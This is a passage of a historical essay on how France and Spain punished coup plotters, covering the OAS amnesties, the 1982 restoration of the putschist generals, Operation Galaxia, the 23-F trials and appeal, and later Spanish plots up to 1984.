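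De Gaulle kept control of the amnesties throughout. Members of parliament introduced 23 amnesty bills between March 1962 and April 1966, but the government refused to put them on the agenda. In November 1967 the National Assembly sent one of the government's own bills back to committee because it did not go far enough. About a third of the 3,662 people amnestied by 1968 received amnesty by presidential decree rather than directly by law.

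The pardons made the original sentences almost irrelevant to the time the leaders served:

| | Sentence | Released | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Marc | 10 years | December 1965 | 4 years 8 months |
| Zeller | 15 years | July 1966 | 5 years 2 months |
| Challe | 15 years | December 1966 | 5 years 8 months |
| Jouhaud | Death, commuted | December 1967 | 5 years 9 months |
| Salan | Life | June 1968 | 6 years 2 months |

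(Gacon's essay in *Traces de la guerre d’Algérie* puts Jouhaud's release in 1966, but the chronology attached to it gives 1967, which fits other accounts.)

Challe surrendered at once, while Jouhaud led a terrorist campaign in Oran after the putsch, yet Jouhaud spent only a month longer in prison. Challe therefore gained little by surrendering. A plotter in 1961 could not have foreseen this, but one in 1970 would have expected to serve about six years for almost anything short of killing the president.

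Electoral calculation explains much of the timing. As Bouchet and Gacon show, the 1964 law preceded the municipal and presidential elections of 1965, and the 1966 law preceded the parliamentary elections of March 1967. The 1968 amnesty followed the mass strikes and student revolt of May. Gacon thinks the government offered it to Tixier-Vignancour and other far-right leaders during the election campaign that followed, and Tixier-Vignancour later boasted of negotiating it. Gacon doubts the popular story that de Gaulle promised it to General Massu in return for the army's support when he flew to Baden-Baden to see the general on 29 May.

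Supporters of a quick amnesty had a strong argument about consistency. In 1966 the centrist senator Jean Lecanuet asked why the government forgave the FLN's killings but not those of the other side. He added that de Gaulle's majority owed its existence to the revolt of May 1958 and should want an amnesty for itself. Le Bellegou (1966) made a similar case on behalf of the Senate's law committee in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles*. He argued that a partial amnesty could not reconcile anyone, and that the convicted leaders had the excuse of a bewildering government policy and had earlier served France.

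René Capitant, a Gaullist who later became justice minister, answered that the two cases differed because the Algerians had fought for national independence, while the OAS had tried to subvert the Republic. France also got a ceasefire in exchange for the FLN's amnesty, and by 1966 the OAS had nothing comparable to offer. Foyer objected to the timing. He said in 1964 that amnesty was for people who had let themselves be forgotten, and that some of the convicted were still preaching revenge. The last known attempt on de Gaulle's life, a bomb that failed to go off at Mont Faron near Toulon, had taken place only four months earlier, which supported his objection.

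By 1968 this objection was much weaker, because the releases of 1965 to 1967 had not led to new plots. Staggering the releases looks sensible, even if de Gaulle did it partly for other reasons, because it let him free a few dozen people and see what they did before freeing more.

### The generals' return to the reserve in 1982

An amnesty passed in July 1974 restored the generals' rank and decorations and placed them in retirement, although the law of 1982 is often credited with restoring their rank. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois Constitutionnelles* (Rudloff, 1982) explains that retirement kept them out of the reserve section, to which French generals normally move at the age limit and from which the defence minister can recall them in wartime. Compulsory retirement is therefore a punishment for a general, and the 1974 amnesty had imposed it on seven men by accident.

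President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, had promised organisations of former settlers that he would resolve these matters, and his government introduced a bill in September 1982. Most of it concerned pensions. It would let people who had lost their posts count the missing years towards retirement. About 2,000 former officials, policemen and soldiers stood to benefit, including some who had resigned in protest against torture. The bill would also move the seven generals into the reserve.

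Many Socialist deputies, who had entered politics by opposing the Algerian war, revolted and amended the bill to exclude the generals from both the pensions and the reserve. According to Rudloff's summary, they mainly feared that the original text would suggest that a man could rise against the lawful authorities, commit attacks, and later find his position unchanged. They also thought it unfair to treat commanders as generously as people who had merely followed them.

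Rudloff's Senate committee wanted the bill to cover the generals again. It argued that an amnesty wipes out an offence without approving of it, that reconciliation allows no exceptions, and that excluding seven men for political reasons had no basis in law. The committee also noted that the bill offered nothing to the victims, which both sides had overlooked. Many victims had received compensation under earlier laws, but some had received none or too little, and the committee proposed giving them the same pension rights as their attackers.

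The government restored the generals through Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings the government down. The Socialist majority was unwilling to do that, and the law took effect in December.

The measure posed no practical danger, because Salan was 83 and would not command troops again. The deputies worried about what younger officers would learn from it, and there is little evidence on that question. France has had no coup attempt since, but French Algeria had been a lost cause for twenty years and nobody had an obvious reason to attempt one. The deputies were right that the law weakened the public verdict on the putsch, because it gave a general who had rebelled in 1961 much the same official status as one who had stayed loyal.

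### Why the OAS disappeared

Police work broke up the OAS leadership. In September 1961 the gendarmerie arrested the courier Maurice Gingembre on a plane to Algiers, and his papers led to several senior members. In December, two hundred police inspectors arrived in Algiers solely to fight the OAS. Between 25 March and 20 April 1962 the authorities captured Jouhaud, Degueldre and Salan. But the violence in Algeria did not fall. Some of the worst killing came in May and June, when all three were in prison, so the arrests cannot explain why the campaign there ended.

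Independence explains the end of the OAS's campaign in Algeria much better. The OAS there lived among a European population that hid it, funded it and joined its demonstrations. It lost that support when hundreds of thousands of these people left for France in the spring and summer of 1962. Independence in July then left it without a purpose, and its campaign in Algeria ended within weeks.

But the men who wanted to kill de Gaulle kept trying after independence, with the attack at Petit-Clamart, the bomb at Mont Faron, and a plot at the École militaire in Paris that police discovered in February 1963. Arrests ended these small groups because nobody replaced the men who were caught. French agents seized Colonel Antoine Argoud, one of the last important leaders, in Munich in February 1963, and the State Security Court sentenced him to life in prison that December.

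The OAS never had much support in mainland France, as the referendum of January 1961 had shown. It lost more in February 1962, when a bomb meant for the culture minister, André Malraux, badly injured a four-year-old girl named Delphine Renard, and her photograph turned many people against the group. This lack of support mattered mainly afterwards. About 20,000 people joined a pilgrimage to Chartres for the prisoners in September 1963, but when Tixier-Vignancour campaigned for president in 1965, with the generals' amnesty as a main theme, he won about five per cent of the vote. Most former settlers wanted compensation and housing more than revenge, and many left the amnesty campaign as it turned into a general attack on the Republic.

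### Whether severity provoked the violence

The OAS was active before the trials. The closest match in timing between a sentence and OAS attacks came in July 1961, when the tribunal sentenced the fugitives to death on the 11th and the OAS resumed its attacks on the 14th. But Godard had drawn up his structure for the OAS a month earlier, and the timing of the attacks is just as likely to reflect his preparations.

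Later sentences do not show a clear pattern either. The OAS did not stop after the tribunal spared Salan, and the execution of Bastien-Thiry produced no wave of reprisals. Some of his sympathisers treated him as a martyr, and revenge may have been part of the motive for the failed bombing at Mont Faron. But one failed bomb in the seventeen months after his death is little evidence that the execution had a large effect.

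The death sentences of 1961 gave the fugitives little reason to surrender, and Challe's milder treatment did not persuade Salan or Jouhaud to come out of hiding. But Jouhaud's second death sentence seems to have been useful while de Gaulle neither carried it out nor commuted it, because Jouhaud appealed to the OAS to stop after the verdict. He could not have done so if he had been executed in April.

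### What the special courts cost

France created four special courts in less than 21 months. It abolished one because of a verdict, and parliament revived another after the Council of State annulled it. Le Bellegou told the Senate that these courts came from "a certain panic" and some contempt for the separation of powers, as if the ordinary criminal code could not defend the Republic. He also objected to letting the State Security Court settle disputes about who qualified for the amnesty, because he trusted only the ordinary courts to be impartial.

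The government could reply that the ordinary route had failed in the barricades trial, that the OAS was murdering officials, and that the courts' results were mild. These points justify special judges better than the ban on appeals. The State Security Court allowed Argoud to appeal and still kept him in prison. The Military Court of Justice could presumably have let Degueldre appeal too, with a delay of a few months.

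The state also broke its own rules to capture people it wanted. Agents kidnapped Argoud in West Germany and left him tied up in a van in Paris, and the French courts tried him anyway. The 1966 amnesty covered policemen and soldiers who had tortured OAS suspects, just as the 1962 decrees had covered those who tortured Algerians. Those decrees ended the judicial inquiry into the death of Maurice Audin, a young mathematician who had disappeared in army custody in 1957. His widow received no compensation until 1983.

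Parliament created the State Security Court to try OAS members. By August 1968 the last OAS prisoners were free, but the court went on trying spies, Breton and Corsican separatists and left-wing militants. Parliament abolished it in August 1981, after Mitterrand's election.

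## Spain 1978–1983: a light first sentence, the Campamento trial and the appeal

### Operation Galaxia

Antonio Tejero had served time for an earlier plot and had been out of prison for less than a year when he stormed the Spanish parliament in February 1981. Neither Germany nor France has as clear a case of a convicted coup plotter trying again.

Spaniards call the earlier plot Operation Galaxia, after the Madrid café where Tejero met four other officers on 11 November 1978. In *Operación Galaxia*, Muñoz Bolaños reconstructs the plan from the officers' statements to investigators. Tejero was to seize the Moncloa Palace, the prime minister's seat, on 17 November and capture all the ministers during a cabinet meeting there. Captain Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas was to occupy key points in Madrid with units of the Policía Armada, the uniformed state police. The two men expected other garrisons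 to join once they had captured the government.

They had chosen a day when shooting practice would give Tejero about a hundred armed civil guards. The king would be in Mexico, and General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, the deputy prime minister, would be in Cartagena. Far-right supporters would be gathering in Madrid for the anniversary of Franco's death.

But neither man had enough troops of his own, so they approached other officers. Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada served on the staff of the Brunete armoured division, stationed outside Madrid. He declined to join but said he would try to keep any of the division's units from opposing them. The plotters also wanted the police academy's 1,200 trainees, but on 15 November the major they were counting on to bring them told his commander about the plot. The news reached CESID, the military intelligence service, and the government had Tejero and Ynestrillas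 arrested.

Muñoz Bolaños thinks the plot was a real conspiracy, and the evidence supports him, since the plotters had settled the target, the day and where their men would come from. Some senior officers did not take it seriously. General José Vega Rodríguez, a former army chief of staff, called it complete nonsense and a way of letting off steam.

A court-martial tried the two men on 7 May 1980. General José Juste, who commanded the armoured division that the plotters had approached, presided. The authorities had not charged the three other officers from the café, and in court two of them retreated from what they had told investigators. Tejero received seven months and a day, and Ynestrillas six months and a day. In its findings, the court described both defendants as deeply worried about attacks on the security forces in northern Spain, where the Basque separatist group ETA was killing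 soldiers and policemen. Muñoz Bolaños remarks that this passage seemed to justify the plot.

General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid military region, refused to confirm the sentences. He asked the Supreme Council of Military Justice, the highest military court, to increase Tejero's to a year and eight months. The Council rejected his reasons but added one month to each sentence. Muñoz Bolaños can explain the extra month only as a way of sparing Quintana's feelings. Quintana still lost standing with most officers in the Madrid garrison, who had approved of the original sentences. Tejero and Ynestrillas went free in July 1980 because they had already spent longer in custody than their sentences required.

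### Whether a longer sentence would have stopped Tejero

Calderón and Ruiz Platero, cited by Muñoz Bolaños, speculate that 23-F would never have happened if the judges had been stricter, because the two men would still have been in prison. But the government had Tejero arrested in mid-November 1978, so only a sentence of more than two years and three months would have kept him in prison on 23 February 1981. The sentence Quintana wanted would have ended in July 1980, the same month Tejero was actually released.

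The court's failure to remove him from the Civil Guard probably mattered more. The court suspended him only for the length of his sentence. According to the press explainer *Los recursos ante el Tribunal Supremo* (1982), a soldier was automatically removed from the service only if his sentence was longer than three years.

So Tejero went back to being a lieutenant colonel on full pay. He later told investigators that he had acquired six buses, and raincoats for 288 civil guards, so they could cross Madrid without attracting attention. Horowitz reports in *España desclasifica los archivos del golpe de Estado fallido de 1981* that he paid with his family's money and an advance on his salary. On the day of the coup, Colonel Miguel Manchado of the Civil Guard supplied him with men, weapons and vehicles. A dismissed officer would have had no salary to borrow against and found it much harder to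 persuade a colonel to lend him troops.

Galaxia is therefore good evidence for incapacitation, though through dismissal more than prison, and weaker evidence about deterrence. Ynestrillas received almost the same sentence as Tejero but was not tried for 23-F. The army also left Pardo Zancada's career alone after 1978, and on the night of 23 February 1981 he led soldiers into the parliament building to join Tejero.

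### The surrender terms

The government had few good ways of ending the siege. According to Ara's *Six agents of the Spanish secret services were involved*, a special police unit planned to storm the chamber and expected 80 to 110 deaths. The authorities dropped the plan. Tejero, who led the assault, would have escaped trial under an earlier offer. Moldes reports that General Armada came to parliament and, with the general staff's approval, offered Tejero and his men two planes to leave the country, but Tejero did not take them.

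The surrender document of 24 February conceded less than that, though its protection for lower ranks extended to the lieutenants. There was some reason to treat the ordinary guards differently from their leaders. CESID members who got into the building that night spoke to civil guards there, and the agency concluded that only a minority were truly committed and that the rest had been misled into following.

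Negotiators also included written terms for particular officers. Camilo Menéndez Vives, a navy captain, was to have the same conditions as Tejero, but at the Navy Ministry. According to *No hubo en ningún caso mera conspiración, sino rebelión consumada* (1982), a press report on the prosecution's appeal, the prosecutor later cited this clause as evidence that Menéndez had been one of the principal rebels.

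The lawyer Jaime Miralles argued that the whole pact was void. In Diario 16's *La ocasión perdida* (1982), he wrote that officials cannot freely consent to anything while rebels hold the government and parliament hostage. He added that nobody has the power to promise criminals impunity for such an act, and that citizens have a right not to have armed agents of the state who have already betrayed their trust. This last point applies even to guards who are not prosecuted. A government may have good reason to spare a guard who was deceived, but it is not obliged to return him to armed duty.

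### The trial at Campamento

The trial opened on 19 February 1982 in an army building in the Campamento district of Madrid. The Supreme Council of Military Justice, which had added one month to Tejero's sentence in 1980, now tried him for a much more serious crime, along with 32 other defendants. The only civilian defendant was Juan García Carrés, a former leader in Franco's official trade unions. Moldes counts 17 judges, 26 defence lawyers, 69 witnesses and 48 sessions, with more than 370 members of the public following the proceedings.

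The judges had trouble keeping order. Defendants sometimes refused to attend in protest at newspaper reports, and the editor of Diario 16, Pedro J. Ramírez, lost his accreditation. Once, the defendants walked out in defiance of the presiding judge's ruling because witnesses had called them kidnappers. Tejero used his final statement to express contempt for Armada and other army commanders, accusing them of cowardice and betrayal. The court expelled him while his relatives shouted Franco's name.

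But the leaders of 23-F could not use the courtroom as Hitler had in 1924, because Armada, the man Tejero and Milans blamed, was a fellow defendant rather than a protected witness. Their quarrel with him produced testimony that the prosecution could use against all three.

### Royal approval, necessity and due obedience

Milans testified that Armada had assured the plotters that the king knew about the coup. Armada denied that he or the king had been involved. If the king, as commander-in-chief, had approved the coup, the defendants could have claimed they were obeying an order and shifted the blame to a man who was not going to be tried.

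No one has proved that the king approved of the coup, and the files that the government released in February 2026 make it less likely. In a telephone call recorded in those files, he told Milans that no coup could hide behind the king, because any coup would be against the king, and ordered him to withdraw his units. *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* (de las Heras, 2026) places the call minutes after the television broadcast, so it does not show what the king had said to Armada in the preceding weeks. A note in a plotter's handwriting is more useful. Horowitz reports that its writer blamed the failure on the decision not to capture the king and to treat him "as if he were a gentleman". A plotter who thought the king was an accomplice would hardly have regretted leaving him free.

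Tejero may still have believed he had the king's support. In telephone calls the Civil Guard intercepted that day, his wife and daughter said he had told them that Milans, Armada and the king were all behind the coup (Catalan News, *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*, 2026). He told them this before he had a trial to prepare for. Such a false belief may explain why a man with a previous conviction thought his chances were good enough to try again, although it does not create a lawful order.

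The files also contain a CESID note of 5 February 1982, two weeks before the hearings began, which recorded suspicions that the king had met some of the defendants in secret. Horowitz describes another intelligence report from that year, according to which royal officials had met Milans mainly to keep the trial from damaging the Crown. Neither report proves that these meetings took place, and a wish to protect the Crown in 1982 would not show that the king had supported the coup in 1981. If the reports are accurate, though, the defendants had something to bargain with.

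The defence of necessity rests on the claim that breaking the law was the only way to prevent something worse. Tejero told the court that there was a danger of civil war unless someone held the highest offices of the state. But the king had warned Milans on the telephone that whoever rebelled would be responsible for a new civil war.

The defence of due obedience mattered most to the lieutenants who had entered parliament under Tejero's command. Tejero said he had acted on orders from Milans, and Milans pointed to the king. A recent rewording of the military code had weakened this defence for all of them by excluding manifestly illegal orders, and it specifically mentioned crimes against the constitution.

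### The first verdict

The military court announced its verdict on 3 June 1982:

| Outcome | Defendants |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 2 (Milans and Tejero) |
| 3 to 6 years | 12 (including Armada, with 6 years) |
| 2 years or less | 8 |
| Acquitted | 11 |

The maximum sentence was thirty years. Armada received much less because the judges convicted him only of conspiracy, meaning he had agreed on the rebellion with others but had not helped carry it out. They acquitted the lieutenants on grounds of due obedience. They also accepted patriotic motives as a mitigating circumstance for some of the convicted men, as the courts in Leipzig and Munich had done.

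The effect on the officers' careers was smaller still. Only ten of the 32 military defendants were sentenced to more than three years and so faced removal from the armed forces. The other convicted officers faced only suspension, as Tejero had in 1980. If this verdict had stood, 22 officers charged over the coup could have returned to duty.

*If we condemn them all, we will be left without an army*, published in Ara on 26 February 2026, wrongly states that the military court gave all three leaders between three and six years. Only Armada's sentence was in that range. Moldes, writing in the same newspaper three days earlier, gives the correct figures, and the press of June 1982 reported that Milans and Tejero would lose their rank permanently. The mistake makes the military judges look lenient towards everyone, but they imposed the maximum on Milans and Tejero, who had openly commanded troops,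 and were lenient towards most of the people who had helped them. The article's other figures for 1982 also need checking. Horowitz's total of 22 convictions is correct for this verdict, but the final number was higher.

The verdict caused an outcry, and the cabinet decided unanimously to have it appealed. Ministers particularly objected to the court's view that some defendants had acted under due obedience until the king spoke publicly. They argued that soldiers and civil guards owe obedience to the government, so they did not need the king's broadcast to know that taking the government hostage was illegal.

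The cabinet was taking a risk with the army. According to Ara, the defence minister, Alberto Oliart, gave the warning about being left without an army, but he defended the appeal in public. The two positions are compatible because nobody was proposing to try all 200 or so guards, and the appeal concerned only people who had already been tried.

### How the case reached a civilian court

On 6 November 1980, less than four months before 23-F, Organic Law 9/1980 introduced an appeal from the Supreme Council of Military Justice to the criminal chamber of the civilian Supreme Court. If the coup had taken place a year earlier, the military judges' decision would have been final. Convicted men could appeal only if their sentences exceeded three years, but the prosecutor could always appeal. The government could not appeal itself, but it could order the military prosecutor, through the defence minister,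 to do so.

This law already provided a route to a civilian court, so nobody could plausibly claim that ministers had invented one to get the result they wanted. De Gaulle had lacked that advantage. The law also let the military try its own officers without deciding the outcome alone.

The appeal was in cassation, in which the higher court normally accepts the facts the trial court found and decides whether the judges applied the law to them correctly. A narrow exception covered errors that authentic documents could prove. The prosecution therefore had to show that the military court's own account of events described more serious crimes than the ones it had punished.

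### Completed rebellion or conspiracy

The prosecution put forward twenty grounds of appeal in October 1982, the most important of which concerned Armada. The prosecution argued that rebellion is a single, continuing crime, complete as soon as people rise in arms, whether or not they achieve their aims. The rebellion was therefore complete when Tejero's men entered parliament. The prosecution also argued that people who agree on a common criminal plan are all responsible for the result, even if outside events prevent one of them from finishing his part.

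After the assault began, Armada tried to do his part in the coup. He sought to go to the Zarzuela Palace, the king's residence, where the prosecution said he meant to win the king's support. He later went to parliament and proposed a government under his own leadership. Both efforts failed because others stopped him, not because he changed his mind. On this view he was more than a conspirator, because he had kept acting after the planning was over.

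The prosecutor applied similar reasoning to General Luis Torres Rojas, the military governor of La Coruña, who had travelled to the Brunete division to support the rising and then gone home. The prosecutor said this was not a voluntary withdrawal, because Torres Rojas had been ordered to leave and could see that the plan was failing. Colonel José Ignacio San Martín, the division's chief of staff, had known that Pardo Zancada was taking men to parliament and had not used his authority to stop him.

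In the appeal, the prosecutor also challenged the finding that the plotters had patriotic motives. He argued that such a motive must reflect feelings that all Spaniards share, not the views of a political faction. He added that the proven facts pointed to self-interest, because Armada would have headed the new government and Milans would have chaired the joint chiefs of staff. The plotters had also meant to dissolve a parliament elected by the majority. The Leipzig judges had never asked why Jagow's idea of his country's interests should outweigh the voters'.

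The prosecutor argued that the lieutenants could not claim due obedience because Civil Guard officers pursue criminals for a living and have to know which acts are crimes. Even if Tejero had misled them about where they were going, they could have resolved any doubt once they were inside and saw what he was doing. This argument would be less fair to a young conscript, which may be one reason the prosecutors had concentrated on officers.

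### The judgment of April 1983

On 22 April 1983, the Supreme Court accepted the military court's findings of fact but convicted Armada of rebellion and raised his sentence from six years to thirty. According to the summary in Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 332/1984* (1984), an order in Armada's later constitutional complaint, the judges described Milans as the rebellion's military chief and Armada as its political chief. They also described a double game in which Armada would become prime minister if the coup succeeded, but could present himself as the man who had gone into parliament with a plane and a way out for the rebels if it failed.

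A plotter who lets others carry the weapons and waits to be asked to take over expects little punishment. The military court's verdict had shown that this strategy could work, because Armada received a fifth of the sentence given to the men who had acted openly. The Supreme Court raised S in the earlier deterrence condition for such plotters.

The court rejected the necessity defence and found that no superior order had authorised the rebellion. In total it convicted 30 of the 33 defendants. Torres Rojas and Pardo Zancada each received twelve years. San Martín and Colonel Diego Ibáñez Inglés, Milans's deputy chief of staff, each received ten, and Manchado received eight. The other three defendants remained acquitted, among them Major José Luis Cortina, who had led a CESID unit.

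The lieutenants' convictions were more symbolic. The court gave them one year each, except for Lieutenant Núñez Ruano, who had joined the expedition without being asked and received two. The press report *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas* puts the number of lieutenants at seven, but the prosecution's appeal names eight, which matches the fall in acquittals from eleven to three. Two lieutenants had stood nearby while Tejero shoved the elderly General Gutiérrez Mellado and tried to trip him, but the judges did not increase their sentences, reasoning that rebels cannot be expected to observe courtesies.

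The court did not mention the surrender document in its judgment. According to Ara, the lieutenants with one-year sentences never went to prison, so they kept much of what Tejero had negotiated for them. But the court did establish that a lieutenant who obeys an order to seize parliament commits a crime. This was a reasonable compromise, though sentences this short did not by themselves remove anyone from the service.

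Armada complained to the Constitutional Court that the Supreme Court had claimed to accept the military court's findings and then added new ones. The military judges had found, for example, that Milans said Armada was directing everything, but not that this was true. Armada also said that his superiors had authorised him to make his offer in parliament, and that other people had used his name without his consent. He accused the judges of guessing where they lacked evidence, in breach of the presumption of innocence.

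Manchado raised a similar objection, because the Supreme Court had changed his offence from aiding the rebellion to joining it. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 379/1984* (1984) records the prosecutor's reply that the facts were the same and the court had only judged them differently, which is what an appeal on points of law is for. The convictions stood, though the prosecutor's argument is easier to accept for Manchado, who had knowingly supplied the men and vehicles, than for Armada, whose guilt depended more on his intentions. Increasing Armada's sentence fivefold without hearing the witnesses again is uncomfortable, but he did not deny having offered to lead a government while armed men held the elected one hostage, and his innocent explanation required a great deal of coincidence.

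### What the trial missed

The prosecutors left some participants out of the case. Miralles complained in June 1982 that evidence from the hearings implicated other soldiers and civilians, and that the military court should have ordered proceedings against them on its own initiative. The 2026 files support his complaint most clearly in the case of the intelligence service.

CESID concluded in an internal report that six of its members had known about the coup beforehand or planned operational support for it. The six belonged to a special missions unit that worked with considerable independence. Captain García Almenta had given direct orders to help the plotters and provided radio equipment and vehicles so that three subordinates could support the column on its way to parliament. On 24 February the unit launched a cover operation, called Operation Mister, to explain away what its members had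 been doing.

Only two men from the unit stood trial. Captain Vicente Gómez Iglesias, a friend of Tejero, received six years. The judges acquitted Cortina, the unit's commander, for lack of evidence. The internal report lists only unproven indications against him, so it does not prove the judges wrong. A colleague, Diego Camacho, recalled telling Cortina that people inside parliament were naming Armada as the leader, and then hearing Cortina defend Armada in a speech on the 25th. This is suspicious, but Cortina may have defended Armada because he believed him.

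The case against García Almenta looks stronger, and no court ever heard it. CESID dismissed him and two others and moved some agents out of the unit. Most of those it removed continued their careers elsewhere in the army. The purge ended the men's access to the vehicles and radios they had misused, but the report on what they had done stayed secret for 45 years, so other intelligence officers could not learn from their example.

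Manchado had also complained of unequal treatment, pointing out that nobody had prosecuted the officers of the armoured division whose troops occupied state television and several radio stations. The prosecutor answered that their actions had been quite different in nature and motive. The 2026 files seem to weaken that answer. In an intercepted call, a soldier at the television building said his captain had ordered the men to fire the first shot in the air and the second to hit. Manchado was still guilty, but the soldiers who obeyed that captain had been closer to killing someone than many of the defendants had.

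Little has come out about civilian supporters. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) describes a note on far-right civilians who knew of the plot, with their names blacked out. According to another note, dated 10 May 1983, less than three weeks after the Supreme Court's judgment, a group of businessmen and friends planned to pay into a monthly fund for the people involved in the coup. Supporters who replace a convicted officer's income soften the effect of his punishment, and a court that tries only one civilian can do little about them.

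The release also left gaps. A senior official had ordered calls from parliament to be intercepted during the siege, but the released files contain no trace of the recordings. The cabinet's decision, published in BOE's *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (2026), declassified all material about the coup, but the government controls only the executive's archives. Euronews (2026) reports that the complete Supreme Court case file therefore remains closed.

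## Spain after the trial: new plots, army reform and early releases

### The Manifesto of the Hundred

The first open challenge from the army after 23-F came before the plotters stood trial. On 6 December 1981, Constitution Day, Spanish newspapers printed a protest signed by 46 junior officers and 54 non-commissioned officers. Pérez López and Sánchez Tapia (2023), in *Inestabilidad militar tras el 23-F*, reconstruct its origins, partly from interviews with the organisers. Captain Rogelio González Andradas had first wanted to take a group of officers to the offices of El País to intimidate the newspaper's staff. He and two other captains decided this was too risky and wrote a text instead. In it, they complained of press attacks on the armed forces and on the men awaiting trial, and asked politicians to respect the army's autonomy in matters such as promotions.

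Defence Minister Alberto Oliart feared another coup and had all the signatories confined to their homes for fourteen days. He later wrote that General Quintana Lacaci, who had tried to lengthen Tejero's sentence in 1980, objected to imposing the arrests himself and said it was like being told to stand in front of the tanks. The final punishments were light. Four captains received four months' arrest, five other men received two months, and the rest received between two weeks and two months. The highest military court later halved González Andradas's punishment. Oliart told parliament that more than twelve men had received four or five months, but the judicial orders do not support this. Captain Blas Piñar, who had drafted the text, eventually became a brigadier general.

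Pérez López and Sánchez Tapia conclude that the manifesto was an improper attempt to pressure the press and politicians, not a coup attempt. Sánchez Tapia is a general in the reserve, but the evidence supports their view. The organisers had no plan to seize anything and turned away Ynestrillas, Tejero's partner in the 1978 plot, because of his rank and notoriety. The manifesto could still have helped a plotter, who could see from it which officers were angry enough to break the rules together. The government seems to have understood this, because it ordered commanders to recall their officers and forbid them to sign. In January 1982 it also replaced the joint chiefs of staff, whom Oliart no longer trusted.

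### The plan for 27 October 1982

On 2 October 1982 the government arrested Colonel Luis Muñoz Gutiérrez, Colonel Jesús Crespo Cuspinera and Crespo's brother José, a lieutenant colonel. Spain was due to vote on 28 October, and the Socialists were likely to win. On 11 October, Oliart described the plot to the standing committee that acts for parliament after its dissolution. He refused to discuss anything covered by judicial secrecy, and several deputies complained that they had learned more from the newspapers (Congreso de los Diputados, 1982).

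The plotters meant to act on the morning of 27 October, between 8 and 8.30, after a first round of arrests before dawn. According to Oliart, the plan had four main parts:

1. Small armed groups would seize likely opponents in their homes and occupy government buildings, military headquarters, party offices and the media.
2. Others would take the headquarters of the Madrid military region, remove its commander and proclaim another lieutenant general, who would take charge of all the armed forces.
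3. The plotters would declare a state of war in the Madrid region, and an operation called Marte would begin in the other regions.
4. Troops would close the roads, railway stations and airport, and isolate the capital with three concentric rings.

Artillery would stand ready to fire on the king's residence, the prime minister's residence and the headquarters of the armed forces.

Oliart thought the main difference from 23-F was the order of the targets. Tejero had captured the politicians first, but these plotters wanted to replace the military command before dealing with the government. They may have learned this from the failure of 23-F, when the king and loyal generals were still free to telephone the regional commanders.

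This order of targets also suggests that the plotters had little support among senior officers. They planned to use squads, platoons and perhaps companies, and could not count on a single complete unit. Manuel Fraga, the conservative leader, thought the groups meant to make the arrests probably did not exist. Oliart considered the plan detailed enough to carry out, but admitted that investigators did not yet know how many people had agreed to take part. When the Socialist leader, Felipe González, asked how many names were on the plotters' list, Oliart replied that it named the people they wanted to remove, not their supporters.

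González's deputy, Alfonso Guerra, said some 200 officers were involved and should all be detained, according to The Press' *Spanish judge charges trio* (1982). Guerra was campaigning for an election, and only four men eventually stood trial, so his figure is doubtful. But three men could not have carried out such a plan alone, and Oliart himself believed more were involved.

### Why the government arrested early

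The intelligence services had suspected for months that someone might attempt a coup around the next general election. At the end of August, when the prime minister called an early election, they noticed many more meetings among the people they were watching. Informants then said that any attempt would have to come before polling day.

The government could arrest the suspects at once, or keep following them and perhaps identify the rest of the network. It did not know the date of the coup, so waiting could have been disastrous. The suspects were also meeting more often, and by 1 October investigators believed Muñoz was holding an important part of the plan. That night he drove to Azuqueca de Henares, east of Madrid, with a document case. The government decided to arrest him and the two men he had been meeting most.

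Oliart said that speed was decisive in obtaining evidence. A conspiracy is hard to prove before anyone acts on it, and the papers meant little unless investigators had the full set. A warning would have given the suspects time to destroy them. But the papers did not identify the other participants, and the early arrests alerted those people that the authorities were looking for them.

Deputies wanted the government to go further. Jordi Solé Tura, a Communist, asked why it had not suspended officers it suspected. Oliart answered that he would not punish anyone on mere suspicion. This was a reasonable position on punishment, but it left open whether a suspected officer should keep his command in the weeks before an election. The government could have temporarily moved suspects to posts without troops, on full pay, and let a court decide whether they were guilty.

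### The visit to Milans

On the afternoon of 1 October, the day before their arrest, Colonels Muñoz and Jesús Crespo visited Milans del Bosch, who was in custody at the artillery academy in Fuencarral, on the edge of Madrid. Oliart called the conversation lengthy, and deputies said it lasted four hours. Oliart denied press speculation that Muñoz had taken a briefcase with him. Milans had already taken part in one coup and the two colonels were planning another, but nobody has established what the three men discussed, so the visit does not prove that Milans directed the plot.

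Oliart explained that military prisoners had a legal right to visits and that Milans was still in preventive custody because his conviction was not final. He also revealed that one of the colonels suspected in the next plot worked at the academy where Milans was held, and so could enter without applying for a visit.

Milans no longer commanded troops in detention, but he kept his contacts. The Catalan deputy Miquel Roca said that many citizens saw the prisoners' quarters as a kind of sanctuary, and that if the rules allowed such visits, the government could change them. The authorities could have separated the prisoners from each other and from serving officers without cruelty, by still allowing them family visits and access to their lawyers. After the arrests, the government dispersed the 23-F prisoners with the approval of the Supreme Council of Military Justice.

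The council had been divided over how to treat them. Diario 16's *Dos consejeros de Justicia Militar arrestados por ofensas al presidente* (1982) describes its meeting of 17 June, two weeks after the Campamento verdict, on the convicted men's request for milder custody. The members split seven to seven, and the president, General Federico Gómez de Salazar, used his casting vote to refuse. He also placed two members under house arrest for disrespect. Two others, who had supported the lenient verdict, could not vote because they had reached retirement age. If they had been retired a few weeks later, Milans might have been held under even looser conditions.

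### The court-martial of 1984

The three officers went before a court-martial in April 1984, together with Lieutenant Colonel Juan Fernández Hidalgo, who had been arrested after them. The Press' *Trial of Spanish colonels starts* (1984) reports that the prosecution relied entirely on the seized documents, which contained timetables, lists of "dangerous journalists" and instructions for intimidating the public. The plotters expected tacit support from the United States, Britain and the Vatican. They also thought a violent terrorist attack would be an ideal justification, but that they could not count on one unless they could provoke it.

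Muñoz admitted drawing up the plans but said he had done it "just for fun", as a tactical exercise like planning an invasion of Portugal. He could make this defence because the government had made its arrests before any soldier moved. The lists of journalists and the estimates of foreign support made the defence hard to believe.

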